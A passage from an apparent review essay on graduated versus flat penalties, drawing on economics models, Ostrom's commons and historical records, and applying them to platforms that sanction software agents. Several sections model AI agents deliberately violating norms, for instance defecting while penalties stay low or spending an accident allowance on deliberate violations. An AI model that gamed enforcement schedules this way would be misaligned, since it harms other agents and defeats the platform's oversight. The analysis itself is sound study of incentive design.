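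Dana gives a different reason for falling penalties, that known offenders are easier to catch because inspectors know whom to watch after finding a violation. If the harm is 100 and the detection rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2 after a conviction, the best fine falls from 1,000 to 500. Dana adds that people give too much weight to recent, vivid experiences and are overoptimistic about escaping detection until they are caught, so the same fine frightens them more the second time. He considers the argument strongest for regulatory offences, which often stay hidden unless someone inspects.

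The point about detection applies at least as well to software. A platform that normally checks one post in a hundred can check every post by an agent with a record of violations, and this adds little work if few agents have one. The point about vivid experience concerns people, although a reinforcement learner that has just been penalized will also lower its estimate of the violation's value.

### Rising and falling fines in the laboratory

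*Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model* (Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues, 2017) tested the prediction that fines deter more if they fall after a first conviction than if they rise. Human subjects made a risky decision in two stages, and the fine depended on whether they already had a conviction. In theory, a low first fine makes it worthwhile to offend and to continue until caught.

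Falling fines reduced risky behaviour more. The difference remained when Anderson and colleagues controlled for the fine in the current decision, which suggests that people also considered the later fine. Subjects also offended less after a conviction, as Dana's argument about vivid experience would predict, even though the conviction did not change their chance of detection. However, the experiment covers only two decisions with a known end, which is the setting where the theoretical case for falling fines is strongest.

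A record can also change how often inspectors visit. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports an experiment in which participants moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, depending on whether earlier inspections had found them compliant. Their compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicts, and a simple model of bounded rationality explained the gap. A programmed agent that calculates its expected returns exactly should behave more as the theory predicts.

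### Offenders with different motives

Many arguments for rising penalties assume that offenders differ in ways the authority can't see. *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1991) divides a driver's gain from speeding into two parts. The acceptable gain, such as getting to a hospital sooner, counts towards social welfare and changes from trip to trip. The illicit gain, a thrill from endangering others, does not count and is constant for each driver. Ideally, people would speed only when their acceptable gain exceeds the harm.

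In the paper's numerical example, the harm is $7,500, the acceptable gain is $5,000 or $10,000, and the thrill is worth $15,000 or $25,000, with all combinations equally common. A thrill-seeker in no hurry gains $30,000 in total, while a calm driver on the way to hospital gains $25,000, so a flat fine high enough to deter the thrill-seeker also deters the driver going to hospital. Welfare is $1,250 per person under either a low or a high flat fine, but rises to $1,875 when the fine is low for the first offence and high for the second.

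The rising fine improves the outcome partly because it gives drivers a reason to keep a clean record. Suppose the fine is $22,000 for a first offense and $32,000 for a second. A thrill-seeker in no hurry would gain $8,000 by speeding now but would face the higher fine on the next trip. Over both trips, speeding now is worth $9,500 on average and waiting is worth $10,500, so this driver waits. The calm driver on the way to hospital has less to gain from a clean record and speeds.

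If the thrill varies from trip to trip and the acceptable gain is constant, the ranking reverses. Fines that fall from $34,000 to $24,000 then produce welfare of $1,562, compared with $1,250 for flat fines and $625 for rising ones. If both gains vary, or neither does, the fine should stay the same. A designer would need to know which part of an agent's gain is stable. Rising fines might suit bursts of requests on a shared server, if the owner's real needs change daily while some agents always benefit from slowing down their competitors.

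Buehler and Eschenbaum show that if each offender's gain stays constant, the fact that repeat offenders have shown they gain more than others does not alone justify fining them more. An authority that can commit to its fines in advance can then do no better than keep them level. In their model, rising fines are best only if the authority cannot commit and gives offenders' gains less than full weight. Such an authority later lowers the fine for people with clean records to collect more payments, and some offenders wait for the lower fine. This explanation is unlikely to apply to a platform that publishes its schedule and lets software enforce it, because the platform has committed to its fines in advance.

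### Offenders who learn to evade

Fines may also need to rise because experienced offenders are harder to catch, which is the opposite of Dana's assumption. Mungan (2010), in *Repeat Offenders*, combines the two effects in a two-period model. Let *p* be the detection rate for a first offence. Experience of offending lowers the rate by *E*, and going through a conviction lowers it by a further *X*. The authority's knowledge of a convicted offender raises it by *L*. The ideal outcome is that people offend only if their gain exceeds the harm. Rising fines can achieve this if

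*E*/(2 − *p*) + *X* > *L*,

and otherwise they cannot. Mungan's examples of offences that may meet the condition include speeding, littering and travelling without a ticket, where offenders can learn how inspectors work but inspectors learn almost nothing about them.

For software agents, whether the condition holds depends largely on memory. A marketing agent that stores which phrases passed the platform's filter gets better at evasion. An agent that keeps no memory between sessions can't improve this way, so *E* and *X* are zero. If the platform uses its own records to watch that agent more closely, *L* is positive and the condition fails.

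Dana's own explanations for rising penalties depend more on human society. A first conviction for securities fraud damages a reputation far more than a fourth does, so a rising legal penalty may just offset a falling social one. Escalation may also express moral condemnation, which matters to people who obey rules for moral reasons but not to an agent that only maximises its reward.

### Saving on costly punishment

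Miceli's own explanation is that punishment is costly and some people will offend whatever the penalty. Heavy penalties for all first offenders would be wasted on those people, so it might be cheaper to start low and raise the penalty only for repeat offenders. The idea is plausible, but the two-period model in his working paper does not support it.

Suppose a violation does harm of 10, each unit of penalty costs the platform 1 to impose, and the platform detects every violation. Some agents are undeterrable, and all others gain 5 per violation. The average cost per agent over two periods, counting both harm and punishment, is then:

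| Penalties for first and second violation | 40% undeterrable | 80% undeterrable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 and 5 | 16 | 22 |
| 10 and 0 | 12 | 24 |

The falling scheme needs a first penalty of 10 because that penalty must also outweigh the gain from the unpunished violation that follows. The cost of the rising scheme is always halfway between the other two, so it is never the cheapest. Miceli leaves out the option of never punishing, and so concludes that rising penalties can be best. But the assumption that lets him leave it out also makes the falling scheme cheaper than the rising one.

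Rising penalties work better when there is no known last period. In the main model of *Optimal Penalties for Repeat Offenders* (Endres and Rundshagen, 2016), each offender has a constant gain from offending and some probability of still being around in the next period. The authority wants to minimise the harm from offences plus the cost of punishment. Without a known end, an offender who faces falling penalties offends either always or never, just as under a flat penalty. A falling schedule therefore costs as much as a flat one that allows the same number of offences, and the best rising schedule costs less.

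In one of their examples, gains are evenly distributed between 0 and 10, the detection rate is 0.5, the maximum penalty is 10, and 90% of potential offenders remain from one period to the next. If the first conviction carries no penalty and every later one carries the maximum, 5.9 of a possible 10 offences occur per period, and the penalties total 20.5. A flat penalty of 8.2 would allow the same number of offences, but the penalties would total 24.2. Under the rising schedule, offenders who gain less than 5 stop after their first conviction, so the authority punishes only those who continue despite the maximum penalty.

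The cheapest schedule in this model imposes no penalty up to a certain number of convictions, then at most one intermediate penalty, then the maximum. This resembles a free allowance followed by exclusion more than Johnson's gradual steps from a warning to a ban. The saving also requires that punishment is costly and that some offenders ignore even the maximum. If the maximum deterred everyone, the authority could threaten it for the first offence and never have to impose it. When Endres and Rundshagen shorten the model to two periods, falling penalties are sometimes the cheapest again.

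### Warnings for agents that do not know the rule

Offenders in these models know the rules, but *Optimal Warning Strategies* (Mungan, 2013) adds people who do not. A penalty they have never heard of cannot deter them, and punishing them also does harm, which Mungan attributes to weaker ties between citizens and the authorities. A warning informs them without this harm, but it also lets people who know the rule break it once without penalty. The authority may therefore do best to warn some first offenders and fine the rest. The share it should warn falls as more people learn the rule, so warnings suit new rules better than old ones, and publicity can partly replace warnings.

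Rules are easy to publicize when the agents are language models, because a platform can put them into the instructions of every agent that joins. Warnings are then useful mainly where the wording leaves the boundary unclear. A reinforcement learner can use a warning only if it affects the agent's reward or appears among its observations. Accidental violations can also justify rising penalties. *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* finds that they do so when offenders have limited wealth and the gain from the offence is large, because rising penalties make honesty more attractive.

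### A penalty of λ times *k*

Under the graduated rule in *From Firms to Computation*, a player whose defection counter is *k* serves an extra λ*k* years in jail for defecting. Without the sanction, each player serves 1 year if both cooperate and 2 years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the partner serves 3 years. Defecting therefore saves a player 1 year whatever the partner does, and the penalty outweighs that saving once λ*k* exceeds 1.

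The counter starts at zero, but the paper does not specify whether it includes the current defection. If it does, the first defection costs λ. If it doesn't, the first defection is free. With λ = 0.3, the two versions compare as follows:

| Defection | Penalty if counted | Net gain | Penalty if not counted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
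| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fourth | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

An agent can profit from three defections in one version, saving a total of 1.2 years, and from four in the other, saving 2.2 years. A cooperating partner loses 2 years from each defection, so the partners lose 6 years in the first version and 8 in the second. If every defection were sure to be detected, a flat penalty slightly above 1 year would have prevented them all.

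*From Firms to Computation* argues that forward-looking agents will avoid even lightly punished first violations because they foresee the later penalties, but the rule as stated gives them no reason to. A high counter does not harm an agent that has stopped defecting, so an agent can defect for as long as it is profitable and then cooperate for good. Endres and Rundshagen likewise find that, under rising penalties in general, offenders continue for as long as their gain exceeds the current expected penalty. Foresight matters if a low counter has some other use. An agent that expects larger gains later might save its lightly punished defections for them, as the thrill-seeker does in Polinsky and Rubinfeld's example. It might also hold back if its partners would retaliate.

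The calculation so far is for a platform that detects every defection. Suppose it detects only a quarter of them and the counter excludes the current defection. The expected penalty is a quarter as high, so defecting remains worthwhile until the counter reaches 14 instead of 4. The counter rises only once in every four defections on average, so the agent defects about 56 times before it stops, instead of four, and saves about 29 years. A flat penalty would only have to rise from just above 1 to just above 4 to deter the agent completely. Poor detection weakens a rising schedule more than a flat penalty because it slows the escalation as well as lowering the expected penalty.

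The paper also suggests letting the counter decay. Suppose again that the platform detects every defection, but the counter loses 10% of its value each round. A short-sighted agent that defects whenever the current penalty is below 1 does so 41 times in 100 rounds. It saves only about 4 years, because its frequent defections keep the counter high. An agent that plans ahead can save about 12 years by defecting every fifth round, or 20 times. Foresight halves the number of defections in this example, so the paper is partly right about foresight when the counter decays. But the agent never stops defecting, whereas with a permanent counter it stopped after four defections. Slower decay makes defections rarer. If the counter loses 1% per round, the agent saves the most by defecting about every 50 rounds.

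A designer could raise the low penalties for the first defections by adding a fixed amount to the rule, so that each defection adds 1.1 + λ*k* years to the agent's sentence. If detection is certain, an agent that saves 1 year by defecting would then serve more time overall, even for its first defection, and the λ*k* term would matter only for agents that gain more than the designer expected. But an agent that defects once by mistake would also serve at least 1.1 extra years, and the paper's reason for starting low was to leave room to forgive first mistakes.

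## First warnings and small fines in human commons

Elinor Ostrom also favoured low first penalties because they leave room for honest mistakes. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) examined pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had governed for at least a century, and in one case for more than a thousand years. She derived eight design principles from them. The fifth is that fellow users, or officials who answer to them, usually impose graduated sanctions on people who break a rule, depending on the "seriousness and context of the offense".

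Her wording covers penalties that rise with the severity of a violation and penalties that rise with repetition. Later researchers have used "graduated" in both senses, so evidence for the fifth principle often also supports proportional sanctions, and it can be hard to tell which of the two mattered.

### Water thieves and mountain detectives

In the dry east of Spain, farmers have shared canal water under their own rules for at least 550 years. Around Valencia, when water is low, the farms along a canal take turns, and each farmer may use as much as the crops need. Farmers don't know exactly when their next turn will come, and in a dry season stolen water could save a whole crop. Guards called ditch-riders patrol the canals, and the farmer next in line watches the one ahead. Every Thursday a water court meets outside the cathedral, hears disputes in public without lawyers, and decides on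 the spot.

Books of fines survive from Castellón, a similarly organised irrigation area, and list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. About 42% were for taking water illegally, and the rest were for harming others, for example by flooding a road. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appear only once. The officials could have imposed high fines, but the historian Thomas Glick found that they charged a few pennies at most. The amount varied with the seriousness of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's ability to pay. Ostrom, in reporting Glick's findings, does not mention higher fines for repeat offenders, so Castellón is a better example of lenient and roughly proportional fines than of graduated ones.

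Compliance was still high. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 opportunities a year to steal water. The books record about 200 thefts, or 0.8% of those opportunities. If the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate was 3.2%.

The mountain villages of Japan come closer to graduated sanctions in the strict sense. Their common land was closed except on set days, so a guard who met someone there on any other day knew at once that they were breaking the rules. Many villages hired young men as "detectives", who patrolled on horseback in pairs. For an occasional violation, a detective could demand cash and sake and keep both. The village also took the illegal harvest, and offenders had to pay a further fine to get their tools and horses back. The written codes set escalating penalties based on the offender's past behaviour, up to ostracism and finally banishment.

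Detectives could also take the reason for a violation into account. A detective in the village of Hirano found thirty people cutting poles on closed land, among them the heads of leading households. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. Their fine was a donation to the village school. In another village, nearly everyone stole wood during the depression of the 1930s, and witnesses kept quiet because they expected the problem to pass. But when a drought struck the village of Shiwa, where a single broken dike could do great harm, all the adult men responded to the greater temptation by patrolling the dikes together every night, which made detection more certain.

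In some commons, even first fines were high. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, and Ostrom describes the fines for breaking it as substantial. The official who imposed them could keep half. Violations were easy to detect because the herdsmen had to count the cows on arrival to work out each family's share of the cheese.

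### How a fine below the gain can work

Ostrom reports that fines in these commons were rarely more than a small fraction of what a violator could gain. Such fines cannot satisfy the deterrence condition *s* ≥ *g*/*p*, which requires a fine at least as large as the gain even if the guards catch every violator.

Confiscation explains part of the puzzle. The condition assumes that violators keep their gain when someone catches them, but the Japanese villages took the harvest back. A violator then gains *g* only if nobody notices, and otherwise pays *s*, so a violation is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *ps* on average. The fine deters when

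*s* ≥ *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If violators who are caught also lose their gain, the fine needed to deter a violation that gains them 2 falls only from 8 to 6 at a detection rate of 0.25. At a detection rate of 0.9, it falls from 2.22 to 0.22, about a tenth of the gain. The same calculation applies to software and villagers. A platform that detects nearly every violation and can reverse it, for example by cancelling a sale, needs to add only a small penalty.

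Water that has already soaked into a field is harder to take back. For such cases Ostrom borrows the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who developed it to explain why people pay taxes. Most taxpayers pay without direct coercion, as long as they believe the government keeps its side of the bargain and other people pay too. Coercion matters mainly because it assures those who pay that others can't easily get away with not paying.

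On this account, even a tiny fine gives people information. Offenders learn that the guards are watching and that others who try the same will probably be caught, so they have more reason to trust that others comply. Neighbours hear about the case, and the offender's reputation suffers. The person who discovers the violation learns how common cheating is and can judge whether it still makes sense to follow the rules. Ostrom thinks this is enough for someone who normally complies but broke a rule in a bad year. A heavy fine might instead cause resentment and make that person less willing to comply later. Someone who keeps breaking the rules is a greater threat, because others may conclude that complying is foolish, so the penalties have to rise.

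A mild first penalty lets cooperation continue after a violation. Many theoretical models of cooperation at the time instead assumed that a single violation leads everyone to stop cooperating for good. Ostrom had not seen this in any of the cases she had read about or observed.

How much of this carries over to artificial agents depends on how they decide. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's prisoner's dilemma, a defector gets a higher payoff against an obedient partner than against another defector, so learning that others comply makes defection more attractive to an agent that maximises its payoff in a single round. Reassurance helps only if the agent cooperates on condition that others do, either because a designer programmed it that way or because it has learned that doing so brings higher payoffs over repeated encounters. Ostrom's villagers dealt with each other repeatedly all their lives.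 They farmed the same plots every year, expected their children to inherit them, and depended on their neighbours' good opinion in many other matters. Loss of reputation may have been a much heavier penalty than the pennies they were fined, and a platform that copies only the small fine would leave it out.

Small first fines can also be worthwhile because users differ. Iwasa and Lee (2013) reach this conclusion with a mathematical model in *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*. A simple example, separate from theirs, shows one way this can happen. Suppose 90 of 100 irrigators steal water only in an emergency, which each faces once in ten years, and the stolen water saves a crop worth 50. The other ten are opportunists who have 25 chances to steal each year and gain 5 from each theft. Guards catch half of all thefts.

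| Fine for first and later convictions | Thefts by opportunists in the first year | Total fines paid by the other 90 in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 250 | 4.5 |
| 20 and 20 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 and 20 | 20 | 4.5 |

A fine of 20 costs a thief 10 on average. It deters the opportunists but not a farmer who is about to lose a crop. The 90 ordinary farmers therefore pay fines that prevent no thefts and may cause the resentment Ostrom describes. Under the rising fines, each opportunist steals about twice before the first conviction and then stops, while ordinary farmers with a clean record pay only 1.

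Graduated fines lose this advantage if everyone is alike. In a group of ordinary farmers, a flat fine of 1 would be enough, and in a group of opportunists, a flat fine of 20 would deter everyone, so nobody would pay it. A shared server with a request limit may have a similar mixture of users. The platform would need to let old violations expire, or an ordinary user who exceeded the limit in a second emergency would be fined 20, however many years had passed since the first.

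### Commons that lasted and commons that failed

Ostrom selected these cases because they had endured, and she called her list of principles "still quite speculative". Successful commons alone cannot show that a principle contributes to success, because failed commons may have followed it too.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, made the comparison with the literature that had appeared since. They coded 91 studies and 77 individual cases, mostly of forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. For each case they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present. If a description was silent or too ambiguous, they left the entry blank. For graduated sanctions, 36 cases had both entries:

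| | Graduated sanctions present | Graduated sanctions absent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 13 | 4 |
| Failed | 7 | 12 |

Of the 20 communities with graduated sanctions, 65% succeeded, compared with 25% of the 16 without them. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p-value = 0.019). Graduated sanctions had a moderate correlation with success, at 0.40 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The correlation was 0.79 for having monitors who were users themselves or accountable to users. Seven of the eleven conditions that Cox and colleagues examined had a stronger association with success than graduated sanctions did.

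The review does not compare graduated with flat sanctions. A community without graduated sanctions may have punished every violation equally or had no working sanctions at all. The review also does not separate penalties that increase with the severity of a violation from those that increase with repetition, because Cox and colleagues count both as graduated.

One study suggests that enforcement mattered more than the schedule of penalties. Three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra had graduated penalties on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Some critics doubt that communities with strong social ties need formal sanctions. Frances Cleaver found that villagers in the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus about water. The village that seemed to manage its water best also cooperated on many other things.

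### Written penalties in 24 historical commons

Most of this evidence covers no more than a few decades. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) followed the written rules of 24 Dutch, Spanish and English commons over centuries. They collected the rules from the commons' books and court records, and coded whether each carried a penalty and, if so, what kind.

Their example of a graduated sanction comes from Exel in the Netherlands. In 1621 the commoners there complained that some people kept too many sheep, and agreed to count everyone's flock on Saint Lambert's Day, in late September. Owners with too many would pay 6 stuivers (a small coin) for each extra sheep for a first offence and double that for a second. The rule left the amount for a third offence open. An owner with ten sheep too many would pay 60 stuivers the first time and 120 the second. The fine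 was proportional as well as graduated, like the combined fine for the fishing agent that exceeds its quota.

Other Dutch schedules had different shapes:

| Common and year | Violation | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coevorden, 1617 | Grazing unbranded animals | 1 daalder | 1 daalder | Animals confiscated |
| Exel, 1621 | Keeping too many sheep | 6 stuivers per sheep | 12 stuivers per sheep | Left open |
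| Raalterwoold, 1806 | Collecting manure | 2 gulden | 6 gulden | 12 gulden |

Raalterwoold's fine stayed at 12 gulden from the third offence onwards. In Coevorden, offenders received two mild fines and then lost the animals. This resembles the cheapest schedule in Endres and Rundshagen's model, where penalties stay low for a while and then jump to the maximum.

Such schedules were rare, however:

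| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of commons | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Average lifespan in the records (years) | 332 | 242 | 154 |
| Average number of regulatory acts per common | 369 | 184 | 66 |
| Sanction-related | 42% | 45% | 79% |
| Graduated sanctions | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Differentiated sanctions | 1% | 27% | 0% |

A regulatory act is an entry in the records that creates or changes a rule. The "sanction-related" row gives the share of these acts that carried a penalty. De Moor and colleagues do not say what the percentages in the last two rows are shares of. If they are shares of all regulatory acts, about one in six Dutch acts with a penalty had a graduated one. If they are shares of the sanctions, one in fourteen Dutch sanctions was graduated. In either case, the percentages count penalties written in the records, whether or not anyone paid them.

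Differentiated sanctions, which were common in Spain, depend on the circumstances of the violation or the status of the offender. For example, a fine could be higher for a violation at night or for someone who held an office. An agent platform could similarly penalise an agent more if it has special permissions, whatever its record.

De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions were less important than Ostrom suggested, and that commoners who governed themselves needed fewer sanctions of any kind. Dutch users met regularly to decide their own rules, and Spanish users took part in the village council. In England, the local manor court made the rules, although commoners served on its juries. People who help write a rule may understand the reasons for it and feel more responsible for the shared land. Consistent with this, the share of Dutch rules with a penalty fell over the life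 of a common, while the English share rose until almost every new rule had one.

The comparison between countries is weaker than the number of rules suggests, because it rests on three legal systems and a few regions. The type of record may also matter, since many English rules come from "paine lists" (a pain was a penalty), whereas the Dutch books mix rules with the minutes of meetings. The English commons were also recorded as lasting an average of 154 years, below the 180-year minimum that De Moor and colleagues give for including a common.

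Informal sanctions left no trace in these archives, and some written rules have been lost. In Castellón, officials could impose high fines but in practice charged pennies, which they adjusted to the case. The written maximum alone would make the system look severe. Guards elsewhere may likewise have let first offenders off with an unrecorded warning, so graduated sanctions could have been common in practice even though they are rare in the written rules.

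In Coevorden, the Dutch common with the most graduated penalties, 25 of the 99 graduated sanctions concerned three duties: branding horses, burying dead animals, and maintaining fences and ditches. De Moor and colleagues point out that neglecting these duties put crops and livestock in immediate danger. People can also forget such duties and then quickly correct the lapse, so a mild first penalty can serve as a reminder.

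The data show that a common could last for generations without writing graduated penalties into its rules. Since all 24 commons lasted a long time, though, comparing them cannot establish whether such penalties helped commons survive.

### Correlation and experiment

The association that Cox and colleagues found could exist even if graduated sanctions themselves had no effect. A well-organised community may have graduated sanctions, accountable monitors and regular meetings all at once, and Cox and colleagues tested each principle separately because too many entries were missing to combine them. The condition of the resource can also influence the rules. In a study of 95 community forests in India, those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when their forest was already degraded. If communities adopt sanctions for the same reason, sanctions could look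 less useful than they are.

An experiment avoids these problems because the researcher decides which groups get which rules. In *Learning from regulatory failure* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2024), 288 students managed a simulated common-pool resource for real money. Some groups began with penalties but no communication, some with both, and some with neither. Half of the groups then received guidance based on what DeCaro and colleagues call restorative justice, which included discussing whether and why to use sanctions. Groups that had experienced penalties without communication tended to give up on enforcement or use it crudely. With guidance, they coordinated their sanctions and cooperated better. The principles of restorative justice in the paper include warnings before penalties, but the experiment did not compare a mild first sanction with a harsh one, so it is stronger evidence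 for discussing penalties than for graduating them.

The most direct test is a laboratory experiment that van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) report in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*. Participants shared a common-pool resource and could sanction one another. Under graduated sanctioning, the severity of the punishment depended on how much the offender had defected before. The experiment compared this with strict sanctioning, and compared groups that chose their type of sanction with groups that had it imposed on them. Graduated sanctions were more effective than strict ones in the long term.

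Laboratory evidence only partly supported the idea that sanctions work better when groups choose them than when they are imposed. De Moor and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the Dutch and Spanish commons, so the weak result is a reason to be cautious about their explanation. However, DeCaro and colleagues report that groups in their earlier experiments complied better with fines they had voted for or designed themselves.

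Anderson and colleagues found that falling fines deterred more than rising ones, which seems to contradict the advantage of graduated sanctions. But their subjects made only two decisions and faced a fine set by the experimenters, whereas people in a commons game meet repeatedly, impose the penalties themselves and can respond to what others do. A harsh punishment can therefore damage later cooperation. The setting also mattered in the simulations in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, where Shimao and Nakamaru (2013) found that graduated punishment did better when players met at random, and strict punishment when they interacted mainly with their neighbours.

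Van Klingeren and Buskens found experimental support for graduated over strict sanctions among people who share a resource. But graduated sanctions differ from strict ones in that they start mild and later increase, and comparing the two cannot show which of these differences helped. Separating their effects would require a third group with a mild sanction that never increases.

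## Wrongful penalties and automated enforcement

A program that screens posts for deceptive claims judges far more acts than a Japanese village guard did, and it makes more mistakes. A guard who met someone cutting wood on closed land could hardly be wrong about the violation. Suppose 20 of 1,000 posts are deceptive, and a detector flags 95% of them and 5% of the honest posts. It then flags 19 deceptive posts and 49 honest ones. If every flag brings a penalty, 49 of the 68 penalties (72%) fall on compliant agents.

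Honest posts outnumber deceptive ones by 49 to 1 in this example, so even a small error rate on honest posts produces many wrongful penalties. If 20% of the posts were deceptive, the same detector would flag 190 deceptive posts and 40 honest ones, and only 17% of the penalties would be wrong. If 0.5% were deceptive, 91% would be wrong. As sanctions reduce deception, a growing share of them will therefore fall on compliant agents unless the detector also improves.

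### Removal at the first flag or the third

A graduated scheme gives some protection against such errors, because a compliant agent must be unlucky several times before it receives a heavy penalty. Suppose each agent posts once per round and the detector's mistakes are independent of each other:

| Removal at | Compliant agents lost in 20 rounds | Compliant agents lost in 100 rounds | Rounds a constant violator lasts, on average |
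|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 64% | 99% | 1.1 |
| Third flag | 7.5% | 88% | 3.2 |

Waiting for the third flag allows each constant violator about two more violations, but it also lets the platform keep more than half of the compliant agents it would otherwise lose within 20 rounds. Most of this benefit is gone after 100 rounds if flags never expire.

The benefit depends on the detector's mistakes being independent. Suppose instead that 5% of compliant agents write in a style that the detector always misreads, and that it never misreads the others. It still flags 5% of honest posts, but they always come from the same agents. Removing agents at the third flag instead of the first would still expel all of these agents, only two rounds later. Software detectors are prone to this kind of error because they give the same answer to the same input. Having a different kind of detector, or a person,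 review the flags would help these agents more than allowing them more flags before removal.

### What a record reveals about intent

Even when the detector correctly identifies a violation, the platform may not know whether it was deliberate, but the agent's record can help. Suppose 5% of agents violate a norm deliberately in 20% of rounds, and the rest violate it by accident in 2% of rounds. Among 1,000 agents, 10 of the 50 deliberate violators and 19 of the other 950 will violate the norm in a given round. The chance that a violator acted deliberately is therefore 10 in 29, or about 34%. Deliberate violators are ten times as likely as the others to violate the norm in any round, so the chance rises to 84% after violations in two successive rounds and 98% after three.

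A heavy penalty for a first violation would therefore mostly punish accidents, while one for a third violation in a row would almost always punish a deliberate violator. This argument for graduated penalties holds even if agents don't respond to incentives, but it requires some agents to be more likely than others to violate deliberately. If all were equally likely, their records would not help distinguish one agent from another.

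Rounds without a violation are evidence that an agent is not a deliberate violator, but a counter that never falls ignores them. In the example, about eleven such rounds cancel out one violation. An agent with three violations in three rounds is 98% likely to be a deliberate violator, but the probability drops to 63% for three violations in 20 rounds and 3% for three in 40.

The calculation also assumes that accidents are independent of each other. A fishing agent that confuses two units of weight will exceed its quota in every round until someone fixes the bug, and after three rounds the formula will classify it as deliberate with near certainty. Johnson's proposal to treat systematic errors as a sign of hostility has the same weakness. A platform could reduce the problem by notifying the operator after the first violation and not counting further violations until the operator has had time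 to fix the agent.

### Rubinstein's theorem

The economist Ariel Rubinstein proved in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (1979) that an authority can forgive accidents without encouraging deliberate violations, provided it judges each act against a long record. One of his examples is a taxpayer who leaves out some income and says he forgot it.

In each round, an individual chooses whether to commit an act that benefits him and harms society. If he refrains, the act still happens by accident with probability α. The authority sees whether the act happened but not whether it was deliberate, and it either imposes a fixed penalty or does nothing. The individual's payoff is 4 if the act happens and goes unpunished, 3 if it doesn't happen, 2 if the authority punishes a deliberate act, and 1 if it punishes an accident. The authority's payoff is 4 if nothing happens, 3 for an unpunished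 accident, 2 for an unpunished deliberate act, and 1 for a punished accident. Only the order of these numbers matters.

If there is only one round, the authority has two unattractive options. If it forgives the act, the individual commits it deliberately and receives a payoff of 4. If it punishes the act and α is 0.02, the individual averages 2.96 by refraining and 2 by offending, so he refrains but is sometimes punished for an accident. If he refrained and the authority forgave accidents, his average payoff would rise to 3.02 and the authority's would rise from 3.94 to 3.98. But he has no reason to refrain once the authority has promised forgiveness.

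With infinitely many rounds, both sides can reach the better outcome. Rubinstein's authority punishes an act in round *t* + 1 only if the share of earlier rounds in which the act happened exceeds α + α*ₜ*, where

α*ₜ* = √(2*k*α(1 − α) ln ln *t* / *t*)

and *k* is any number above 1. The margin α*ₜ* allows for bad luck, and it shrinks as the record grows longer.

The first part of the proof concerns an individual who always refrains. The share of rounds in which he has an accident converges to α, and the law of the iterated logarithm, a result in probability theory, describes how fast its fluctuations shrink. The margin is just wide enough that his record exceeds the threshold only finitely many times, so he receives finitely many penalties, which have no effect on an average over infinitely many rounds.

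Suppose he also commits the act deliberately at some steady rate. However low this rate is, the margin eventually falls below it, so his record crosses the threshold. The authority then punishes every act until his record improves, and during that time he gets at most 3 per round. This pulls his average back down, so in the long run he can't get more than the 3.02 he would get by refraining.

For α = 0.02 and *k* = 1.1, the thresholds are:

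| Rounds so far | Expected accidents | Acts on record before the next one brings a penalty | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 231 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 20,337 | 0.03% |

A fixed margin fails because an individual can exploit it forever. With a margin of one percentage point, he could deliberately offend in an extra 0.5% of rounds, and the authority would punish him only a finite number of times. With no margin, the authority would punish about half of the accidents of someone who always refrains, however long he complied, because his record is above α about half of the time. A margin that shrinks too fast has the same defect, but one that shrinks more slowly than Rubinstein's still works.

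The policy imposes either no penalty or a fixed one, and the authority becomes lenient again when the record improves, so it is not graduated in the strict sense. It resembles Endres and Rundshagen's model, in which a heavy penalty follows a free allowance, except that this policy's allowance is a rate, so old violations count for less as the record grows.

The individuals in Rubinstein's model care only about their average over infinitely many rounds. A real agent might run for only 100 rounds and use its allowance for accidents to commit a few deliberate violations without penalty. The platform also has to know the accident rate, α, which must be stable. An agent with harder tasks may have more accidents than others and would look guilty under a common threshold. Imperfect detection is easier to handle. If the authority discovers only some of the acts, Rubinstein multiplies α by the probability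 of discovery and adds a similar shrinking margin.

Rasmusen (2001) points out that an accidental act benefits the individual as much as a deliberate one. This applies to an underpaid tax bill, but not to a false flag for something that never happened. A platform could still compare how often an agent is flagged with the detector's usual false-flag rate. The same reasoning should hold as long as violations raise more flags than compliance does.

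### How errors weaken deterrence

False flags also make violations more attractive, because they lower the value of complying. Let *q* be the probability that the platform penalises an agent that complied. Complying is then worth −*qs* on average and violating *g* − *ps*, so the sanction deters if

*s* ≥ *g*/(*p* − *q*).

If an agent gains 2 from a violation and the detection rate is 0.25, the sanction needed to deter it rises from 8 with no false flags to 10 when the false-flag rate *q* is 0.05 and to 20 when *q* is 0.15. If *q* reaches 0.25, no sanction deters the agent, because it is equally likely to be penalized whether or not it commits the violation.

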